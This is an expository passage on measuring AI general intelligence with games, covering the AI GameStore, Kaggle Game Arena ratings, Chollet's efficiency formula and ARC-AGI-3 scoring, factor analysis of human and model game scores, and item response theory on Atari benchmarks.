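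They offer two pieces of evidence that the sample is reasonable. First, they compared descriptions of their games with about 345,000 commercial titles and found close matches in 29 of the 31 largest genre families, although story-driven games, simulations, real-time strategy and quizzes were under-represented. Second, they asked 25 people to play the ten public games and compare them with video clips. On average, participants rated the mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity to the original game and 17 for similarity to an unrelated one. The rewritten games are clearly recognisable, but a 30-second clip can't show whether a two-minute version preserves what makes the original hard after ten hours of play.

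Because the game pauses, a model can think for as long as it likes, but it then has to commit to a full second of actions without seeing their effects. To check whether slow reactions explained the low scores, Ying and colleagues looked only at games that need little coordination. The models still averaged between 5.9% and 8.2%, so slow reactions don't seem to account for much of the gap. *GameWorld* (2026), a test with 34 games, also pauses play so that its scores reflect the quality of decisions rather than their speed. Pausing is sensible for studying decisions, but it doesn't test the ability to think and act at the same time, which Ying and colleagues regard as part of human-level intelligence.

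Keyboard control makes playing easier for the models because they choose each action from a short list of keys. Most phone games use a touchscreen, where the player has to find the right spot and move a finger accurately. Ying and colleagues expect later versions to include cursor movements.

They also report a rank correlation of 0.94 between their ranking of the seven models and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines other kinds of test. This is some evidence that the games measure something broader than skill at phone games, but it is weak because there are only seven models and the top six are statistically indistinguishable on the games.

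### Results from newer models

The 8.5% figure is for models from 2025. A revised version of the paper adds one later run, in which Claude Opus 4.6, working inside the coding agent Claude Code, scored 12.5% on the ten public games, compared with 5.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up. Ying and colleagues attribute the improvement to the software around the model, but the model had changed as well. The scores are also very uncertain because there were only ten games. The 95% confidence interval for the earlier score ran from 2.1% to 16.9%, which includes 12.5%.

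Other collections suggest that current models would do considerably better. *Game2Player* (2026), published in November, tests models on games downloaded from the internet, and the strongest commercial models get about 60% of the way through the tasks. A system built around Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, although *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes that the system's author had developed it on those same games. These percentages aren't on the same scale as the AI GameStore's, so they can't show how far the gap to the median player has closed.

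### Kaggle Game Arena

A human baseline becomes less useful once the best models pass it. Kaggle Game Arena avoids this problem by having models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, launched the arena in August 2025 with chess, and OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition tournament. According to the chess news site Chessdom, the models in the first ranking received the position as text, had no tools, and played at least 40 games per pairing.

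In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in February. Poker tests how models handle risk. Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them through conversation, tests persuasion and lie detection. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from 147,015 matches among 39 models from four companies. The ten games are chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, a version of the board game Hex with hidden stones, a bargaining game, a word-association game for teams and a cooperative coin-collecting game. This selection tests negotiation and communication, which the AI GameStore barely tests.

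To combine the games, they count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and give every game equal total weight. They then look for the set of ratings that best fits the results under this formula:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each score 50% against each other. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424.1, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.1. The 63-point gap means Carbon should score about 59% against Argon. Carbon should score about 88% against GPT-6 Luna, which came last with 77.8. GPT-5.2, the best model in the AI GameStore experiment, was 24th with 176.8, and Carbon should score about 81% against it.

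### What a relative rating can show

Only the differences between these ratings mean anything. Adding 1,000 points to every model would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 424 doesn't show whether a model plays well. Even the top-rated model could be a weak player, like the best in a group of beginners. When Google launched the arena, it acknowledged that specialised programs such as the chess engine Stockfish would beat every leading language model. The pool of 39 includes no such programs and no people, so the ratings don't show how the models compare with either.

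A model's rating can also change when the pool of models changes. GPT-5.5 led the first 23 models with a rating of 310.6, which fell to 283.6 after 16 more joined. Some of the drop may be due to updated software, which Plomecka and colleagues used to retest eight of the original models. They keep the scale steady by holding the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant.

The larger problem for measuring general ability is that a single rating treats each model as equally strong at every game. Carbon ranked first in six of the nine games it played and second in two more. At Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to complete squares, it came last of 39 models, despite writing more than twice as much text per turn as any other. Carbon's predicted score against Claude Fable 5.2 is about 60% based on the overall ratings, but less than 1% based on the ratings for Dots and Boxes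 alone. The failure could be due to a real weakness or a technical fault, and the rating doesn't show which.

Plomecka and colleagues also produce skill profiles, based on 15 AI researchers' ratings of how much each game requires each of six abilities. Carbon is at or near the top in all six, including spatial reasoning, so the failure doesn't show in these averages either. The profiles are more informative about models with similar totals. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart, but Opus 5 was better at most of the board games and Sol was better at poker and bargaining, so Opus 5 would have been clearly ahead if the arena had included more board games.

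The ranking is fairly robust to how the ten games are combined. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, and each kept at least four of the top five models in the top five. Strong models tend to be strong at most of these games, so the weights matter little. The check covers only these ten games, and the ranking could be different with ten others.

Some games, such as checkers and Four in a Row, have an absolute standard because mathematicians or computers have worked out perfect play. *GENSTRAT* (2026) used such a standard for computer-generated betting games and found that no alternative would have improved on 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, measured against perfect play. But the hardest of its games, where the models differ most, are too large to solve exactly on one machine, so only matches between models can rank them there.

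Neither kind of score measures how a model acquired its skill. Google introduced the arena partly because it is hard to tell whether models are solving problems or remembering answers. An opponent's moves soon lead to positions that nobody has written about, but a model may still have read a vast number of chess games and books during training and very little about Hex with hidden stones. Two models with the same rating could have needed very different amounts of experience to reach it.

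## The view that intelligence is how efficiently an agent learns a new game

François Chollet, who denied that Deep Blue's or AlphaGo's skill was evidence of intelligence, thinks a test should account for the experience behind a score. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at new tasks a system gains relative to the priors and experience it uses. Priors are what the system knows before it starts a task.

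In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet argues that developers can get an agent to almost any level of skill at a given game by giving it built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, so a test of intelligence has to control for both.

### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, the credit a system earns for one task is:

credit = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

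For the same level of skill, a system gets more credit if the test goes further beyond its training, and less if it started with more knowledge or needed more practice. The full formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], where Σ adds up the terms for every curriculum C

- T is a task from a chosen scope, such as the tasks people can learn.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as sufficient, and ω (omega) is how much the tester values the task.
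- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty. The shortest program that handles the training situations may not handle the whole task, and GD is the share of the full solution that is still missing.
- P stands for the priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
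- E is the experience, the new information about the solution that training gave the system, relative to the length of the full solution.

Suppose two agents reach the same skill at a game whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The practice levels leave 400 of those bits undetermined, so GD is 0.4. The first agent started with 100 relevant bits and got 300 from practice, so its fraction is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second started with 500 relevant bits and also got 300 from practice, so its fraction is 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.5. It therefore gets half as much credit for the same skill.

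A situation can be new to a system even if its developer anticipated it. Chollet therefore also defines developer-aware generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. To measure it, he calculates GD relative to both the system's training and what the developer built in. If the developer built in the complete solution, GD is zero and the system gets no credit, as is roughly the case for Deep Blue in chess. AlphaZero gets little credit because its practice games left hardly any of the solution to work out.

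Nobody can calculate this formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on shortest programs. It is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Testers should choose tasks that require only priors everyone shares, limit practice, and keep the tasks secret from developers.

Chollet suggested a way to do this with existing games. A developer trains a system on a game, and an independent arbiter then invents several variants that the developer hasn't seen. The variants have to differ enough that a program able to play only the original would fail. The system is judged on how efficiently it learns them. In chess, the arbiter might change how two of the pieces move. A good human player would need some practice to adjust, whereas engineers would have had to reprogram Deep Blue.

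### The design of ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in March 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series and turned to games for the third version. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design.

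Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can use up to five action keys, press an undo key and click on a cell, but many games allow only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The player gets no rules and no explanation of what counts as winning. At launch, the instructions to a model began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explained only how to reply. The foundation publishes four-character codes instead of the games' names, because the names might give away the aim. In the game ls20, the player moves around a map with a symbol and must discover how to transform it to match another one.

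To keep priors equal, the designers allow only "core knowledge", psychologists' term for the basic understanding people have from very early in life. It includes knowing that objects persist and can collide, simple geometry such as inside and outside, intuitive physics such as gravity, and recognizing that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and they don't use green to mean "go". They must also differ from existing video games and from one another, which the designers checked partly by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them.

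Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones get harder by combining what the player has already learned. The designers rejected games that only make one idea bigger or faster. They also aimed for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they accept tutorial levels that a player can solve by luck. Random play solves the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

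### Why the private games differ from the public ones

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The foundation uses 55 of the private games, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The public games are easier than the private ones, which use a wider range of ideas and have little overlap with the public set.

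The foundation made this change because of what it believes happened to the earlier puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that only results on hidden tasks counted as state-of-the-art scores, to reduce overfitting and contamination. Hiding the tasks prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from training on very similar tasks. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the training may cover the style so densely that a hidden puzzle is hardly new. Chollet had made the same objection to AlphaGo, except that here the model reaches the answer through a kind of reasoning it has practised.

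The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the correct ARC colours. Its training data clearly included material about ARC, but that is weak evidence that it trained on generated puzzles, because ARC material had been public since 2019. The colour references also don't show how much this familiarity raised the model's score. The foundation leaves open whether the training was deliberate.

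There is better evidence that training on similar puzzles raises scores. The team that won the 2025 competition trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on synthetic puzzles and then trained it further during the test. The model scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the highest of the 1,455 teams that entered.

Making the private games different in kind weakens this strategy, because imitations of the public games prepare a model less well for the private ones. For the same reason, results on the public games can't replace results on the private ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The drawback of making the private games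 different is that outsiders have to rely on the foundation's account of how different they are.

### How the score works

The ARC Prize Foundation scores agents by how many actions they need, partly to penalise brute force. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes an early contest on a handful of games. The winner, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those first. It completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions. In one game, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned what was clickable.

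The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), compares an agent's action count on each level with a human baseline, roughly the median count among first-time players who completed the level:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², with a maximum of 115%

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Without the squaring, they would get 50% and 10%, which the foundation considers too generous. The maximum stops a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, applies the 115% maximum after squaring. The equation in the launch paper applies it before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but the paper's explanation also gives 115% as the maximum.

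The level scores are then averaged, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on:

game score = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ (level number)

Finally, the game score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The overall RHAE is the plain average of the game scores. Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and fails on the fourth:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
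|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | failed | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 2.25 / 15, or 15%. The three levels the agent completed have a total weight of 6, so its limit was 6 / 15, or 40%. The limit matters only for very efficient agents. If this agent had scored 115% on all three levels, its average would have been 46%, and the limit would have reduced it to 40%.

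An agent can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, because the extra 15% on some levels can make up for lower scores on others. In a game with five levels, an agent that earns the maximum on the first four can use 19% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human count on a level. It argues that this hardly affects the results, since such an agent could earn at most 4% for the level anyway. That is true for that level, but the agent also loses the chance to play the later levels, which carry more weight, so an agent that explores slowly at first and then plays well could score much lower than it would have without the cutoff.

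### Scores from March to December 2026

Under ARC Prize's standard set-up, every model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it selects. At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. In a game with six levels, a model that completes only the tutorial at human efficiency scores 1/21, or about 4.8%. A model that did this in one game out of ten and failed completely in the rest would therefore score about 0.50% overall.

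Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The latest scores in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) are 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Higher scores, such as the 100% for GPT-6.2 in ARC Prize's *Results*, come from a different set-up that preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves.

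The standard set-up has changed a little. In June, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. That month it also gave its testing limit as $10,000, but Astra's best standard run in September cost $26,098. These changes may have helped the later models somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.50% to 81.2%.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. Entries have to run offline, so leaks through commercial models can't account for the result. According to ARC Prize (2026), the entry that had Tufa Labs in the lead at the end of June used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running Python code. The team found that its handmade tools hurt the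 model's performance, and it credited its gains mainly to better base models and the use of images.

For Chollet's purposes, this result is harder to interpret than the commercial models' scores. The team built its system to play ARC-AGI-3, so the score partly reflects its designers' skill. The foundation tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard for this reason. The competition games also come from a different private set, so 72.56% isn't directly comparable with the 81.2% for Fable 5.2.

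### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines recordings of Astra's games, in which the model kept unusually precise notes in a shorthand it invented as it played. In one game with parts that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another, it recorded the turn number, its position, whether it was carrying anything and the direction it was facing.

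When Astra could also write and run code, it built programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added one for combat and another that predicted the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra thus formed a model of an unfamiliar game, tested it and planned with it, which is what the test is supposed to require.

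In the runs that preserved its hidden reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than machines even after machines could finish the games. But frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. Whether they understand the game at all seems to explain most of the difference between their low and high scores.

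### What ARC Prize concludes from the results

In the launch paper, the foundation argued that models reason well only in areas their training covers thoroughly and where they can check their answers exactly. It said that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of the subject, and that highly efficient adaptation by machines was "well outside our reach". Six months later, ARC Prize described Astra as a sharp step up in ability and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

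The foundation doesn't regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, their rules involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal, so they leave out much of what makes life complicated. According to Faisal, the foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which is meant to test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas.

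Anyone who shares Schaul and colleagues' impatience with moving goalposts may object that a new test appears whenever machines pass the old one. ARC Prize can fairly reply that it said before Astra that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and that each version is meant to measure the remaining gap. Because the definition covers *any* skill, no fixed set of games could show that a system satisfies it, but a single skill that people learn much more efficiently would show that it doesn't. A low score is therefore more informative on this view than a high one, and the series would naturally end only when nobody could find another such skill.

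The rise to 81.2% has less clear implications for Chollet's broader theory. Models may have become much better at adapting to unfamiliar situations, which would contradict the pessimism of the launch paper. Or developers may have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, in which case the models needed less adaptation than the scores suggest. The second explanation is less likely because the private games differ from the public ones, but ARC Prize can't rule it out without inspecting the training data of commercial models, which it can't do. New games in a quite different format would help to decide between the explanations, because models that had really become better at adapting should do well on those too.

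### What counting actions leaves out

The launch paper lists several resources that an intelligent system might save, including data, time, computation and risk, but deliberately uses the number of actions as the only measure. This is reasonable for data and risk, since an agent that makes fewer moves sees less of the game and has fewer chances to do something disastrous. But the measure leaves out time and computation, so an agent loses no points for thinking for an hour or running a million calculations before every move.

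The omission matters because an agent can compute instead of acting. Deep Blue searched through vast numbers of positions before each move, but an action count would have made it look very efficient. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test than chess in this respect, because an agent can't search through future positions until it has worked out the rules. Once it has, it can search by brute force inside its own model of the game, without the penalty the score imposes for blind trial and error on the screen.

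Astra's score varied widely with its reasoning effort. Under the standard set-up, it scored 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". More reasoning didn't always raise the score, as the model scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off. The "max" run was also the cheapest of the six, presumably because better thinking avoided many wasted turns. More thought per move therefore doesn't always mean more computation in total, but when it does, the action count doesn't include the extra computation.

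ARC Prize deals with this partly by plotting each score on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* against the price of the run. Astra's best standard run cost about $475 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra was far less efficient by this measure. Prices measure computation imperfectly, though, because they include profit and can change when the model doesn't. Chollet's 2019 paper treats computation, time, energy and risk as separate kinds of efficiency that testers could add to his main formula. Reporting several numbers seems more faithful to that approach than combining them into one.

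The action count also combines the actions spent learning how a game works with those spent carrying out the solution, which Chollet's theory would keep separate. Suppose the human baseline includes 10 exploratory actions and an agent needs 20. If the solution itself takes 40 actions, the agent uses 60 actions to the human's 50 and scores 69%. If the solution takes 5, the agent uses 25 to the human's 15 and scores 36%. The agent explores half as efficiently as the human in both cases, but it scores lower when the solution is shorter. The foundation has estimates of the shortest solution for its levels, so it could subtract those actions and score exploration separately.

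Pretraining, the general training a language model receives before any test, raises a more basic problem. Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but RHAE counts only the moves made in the game. To compensate, ARC-AGI-3 limits its games to core knowledge, so that a model gains nothing from knowing what a key looks like. But pretraining may also have taught the model useful methods, such as how to track the state of a system, write compact notation or search for a route through a maze. Astra relied on all of these. People also bring methods of their own, but nobody has measured the priors of either people or models in the terms of Chollet's formula. Two models with the same RHAE look equally intelligent on the leaderboard even if one needed a hundred times as much pretraining as the other, although by Chollet's definition they may not be.

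## The view that general ability is a hidden trait behind the scores

Legg and Hutter, and later Chollet, started from a definition of intelligence and asked what sort of test would fit it. Psychologists who study mental ability mostly worked in the opposite order, giving people many different tests, finding a pattern in the scores, and inferring a hidden trait from it. Researchers can treat a table of game results the same way, with agents in place of people and games in place of tests. They don't have to define intelligence first, but they still have to choose the games and the agents.

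### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman argued that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. In statistical terms, the scores correlate positively. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. Suppose a large group of people play four games, and their scores correlate like this:

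| | Chess | Tetris | Poker | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Tetris | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Poker | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Racing | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced such a table. One factor is enough here. Each game's correlation with the factor is called its loading, and the loadings are 0.8 for chess, 0.7 for Tetris, 0.6 for poker and 0.5 for racing. If two games have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For chess and Tetris that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and the other five correlations follow the same rule. A single factor that accounts for much of the correlation among many different mental tests is called a general factor, or g.

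The square of a game's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. This share is 64% for chess, 25% for racing, and 43.5% on average. Luck and skills specific to one game account for the rest. Some studies of language models use a related method, principal component analysis, which doesn't separate out the game-specific variation. It gives a higher figure, 57% for this table, so percentages from studies that used different methods aren't directly comparable.

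We can't tell from the arithmetic what the factor is. It might be a general ability, but people who spend more time on games would also tend to score higher at all four, and overlapping skills could produce the same table without any general ability.

Spearman also proposed a principle called the indifference of the indicator. *Checking Different Video Game Mechanics to Assess Cognitive Abilities* describes it as the idea that every cognitive task reflects intelligence to some degree, so intelligence can be measured in many ways. If the principle is right, a test could consist of logic puzzles or of shooting at aliens, as long as the task is mentally demanding enough.

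### Video games as intelligence tests for people

Psychologists have tested this by giving the same people games and intelligence tests. In *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)*, Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015) had 188 university students play twelve commercial video games in a laboratory and take eleven intelligence tests. They extracted one general factor from the games and another from the tests. The two factors correlated at 0.93, which suggests that the games and the tests measured almost the same thing.

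Most of the games were brain-training games, though, which resemble intelligence tests. Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligence and video games*, therefore repeated the experiment with 134 students and ten games for the Wii U console and the iPad. Only two were puzzle games. The others included Space Invaders, the team shooter Splatoon, a pool game and a ski-jumping game. The students weren't experienced gamers, and nearly all the games were new to them. This time the correlation between the two factors was 0.79. The researchers suggest it was lower because these games were less complex and the six tests covered a narrower range of abilities.

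Measuring g with games requires several games, because a single game can be a poor test of intelligence even when the game factor and the intelligence factor correlate at 0.79. The best single test of abstract reasoning correlated with the ten games at between 0.19 and 0.60. If a game loads at 0.6 on the game factor and a test loads at 0.6 on the intelligence factor, their scores will correlate at only 0.6 × 0.79 × 0.6, or about 0.28. This is close to the average of 0.30 in *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with more than 6,000 adults.

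The 2019 model, with one factor behind all ten games, also had to be adjusted because it fitted the students' scores poorly. Quiroga and colleagues improved the fit by allowing for extra similarity between Hook and Rail Maze and between Hook and Blek. In all three games, the player can study a still screen before moving. Unexpectedly, games that seemed to depend on fast reactions had little correlation with the tests of processing speed and were more closely related to reasoning.

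Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, tested 56 experienced players of League of Legends, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The players' online ranks correlated at 0.44 with their scores on a test of completing visual patterns. With so few players, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.60. Rank had little or no correlation with scores on three tests of working memory or on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes.

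In a second study, players aged 22 to 27 ranked higher than younger and older players in League of Legends and the similar game Dota 2, whereas performance in two shooting games only declined with age. Scores on reasoning tests also peak in the early to mid-twenties. This fits the idea that the first two games depend on reasoning, but the evidence is weak because experience and free time also change with age.

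*Videogame Performance (Not Always) Requires Intelligence* reports that practice strengthened the link between scores and intelligence for some games, although one might expect it to weaken as players replace thought with habit. Over ten blocks of practice at games from Big Brain Academy, the correlation with intelligence rose from 0.49 to 0.67, and over 15 hours of a Professor Layton puzzle game it rose from 0.37 to 0.69. The proposed explanation is that these games were moderately complex, kept changing and were new to everyone. This would probably fit Chollet's view of intelligence, because when people start from similar knowledge and practise for the same time, the differences in their scores largely show how well they learn. AI agents being compared rarely have such similar knowledge and practice.

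### Item response theory

An average score treats a win at an easy game and a win at a hard one as equal evidence of ability. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. When researchers apply it to games, the usual formula is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the agent's ability.
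- b is the game's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.
- a is the game's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718…

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated these numbers for Atari games in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*. They counted a result as a success if the agent at least matched the human reference score. The table applies the formula to four of their games and two imaginary agents, with abilities of 1 and 2.

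| Game | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Success at ability 1 | Success at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | −2.65 | 1.45 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Tutankham | 1.37 | 0.58 | 45% | 59% |
| Chopper Command | 1.89 | 3.48 | 4% | 59% |
| Tennis | 8.22 | −0.13 | 72% | 69% |

For the better agent at Chopper Command, a × (θ − b) is 3.48 × 0.11, or 0.38, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.38)), or 0.59. It has the same chance at Tutankham, but a success at Chopper Command is much stronger evidence that an agent is the better of the two, because the weaker one would almost never succeed there. Results at Boxing don't help distinguish the two agents at all.

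Researchers know neither the abilities nor the difficulties at the start. They can begin with a rough guess at each agent's ability, such as its number of successes, and use it to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every game. They then use those estimates to re-estimate the abilities, and repeat the two steps until the estimates barely change.

### What the method showed about Atari and General Video Game AI

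Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo collected published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 Atari games. They also analysed the 23 entries to the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, which played 49 games with five levels each.

Most games had positive discrimination, as a test should, meaning that abler agents were more likely to succeed. This was true of 37 of the 41 Atari games that could be analysed and 148 of the 154 competition levels. The exceptions on Atari were Tennis, Venture, Centipede and Video Pinball. Weaker methods may have done relatively well at Tennis by never serving. The game's difficulty of 8.22, the highest of all, is misleading because its discrimination is negative. The modelled chance of success falls as ability rises, and an agent of ability 0 has a 74% chance.

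The study had to exclude the other eight Atari games because every method got the same result on each. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a preliminary version of the study, lists them. Every method beat the human score at Krull and fell short of it at the other seven, including Montezuma's Revenge.

For ranking agents, the method added little, since the order by ability was almost the same as the order by average score. The more original part of the study is a measure of generality. An ordinary pocket calculator is a general multiplier even though it fails on very large numbers, whereas one that could multiply only even numbers would not be. Failure at hard tasks is compatible with generality, and patchy failure at easy ones suggests specialisation. The measure is:

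generality = 1 / Σ (variance of the agent's results at each level of difficulty)

Suppose there are four easy games and four hard ones, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. One agent wins all the easy games and none of the hard ones. Its results don't vary within either group, so its generality is infinite. Another agent has the same average score but wins two games in each group. The variance is 0.25 in both groups, and its generality is 1 / 0.5, or 2. An agent that loses every game is also infinitely general by this formula, so generality is meaningful only when considered alongside the agent's ability.

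Ability and generality were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.16 on Atari and −0.03 in the competition. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found this reassuring, because better agents had not, on the whole, become better by specialising. But the games were all arcade games or very similar ones, so an agent could be general in this sense and still have no ability at any other kind of task.

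### General factors in language models

Language models suit factor analysis because developers publish their scores on many of the same tests. Two early studies found different factor structures. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one factor that every test depended on heavily, which they named artificial general ability, and a second for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

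Later studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first factor accounted for almost 70%, although two more factors were larger than expected from random data.

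The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but it is based on 19 models and five tests. It also depends on which tests are included. MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was not among the five, and in the same study its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on HumanEval, a programming test.

A large factor found in one set of tests isn't necessarily the same as a large factor found in another. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. When the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, a single factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variation. The models' creativity scores evidently had something in common beyond reasoning, or at least beyond what the reasoning measure captured. In their work on people, Quiroga and colleagues went further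 than most of these studies by extracting factors from two separate sets of tasks and checking how closely the factors matched.

### Linking games to other tests of language models

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to connect models' game results with their results elsewhere. They tested 13 models on Super Mario Bros, Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048 and Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. The 2025 preprint reports that when the models had only the plain game, 40% of the runs were no better than random play. Because scores that close to chance reveal little about ability, the researchers added software that describes the screen in text and keeps notes, which cut the share to about 13%.

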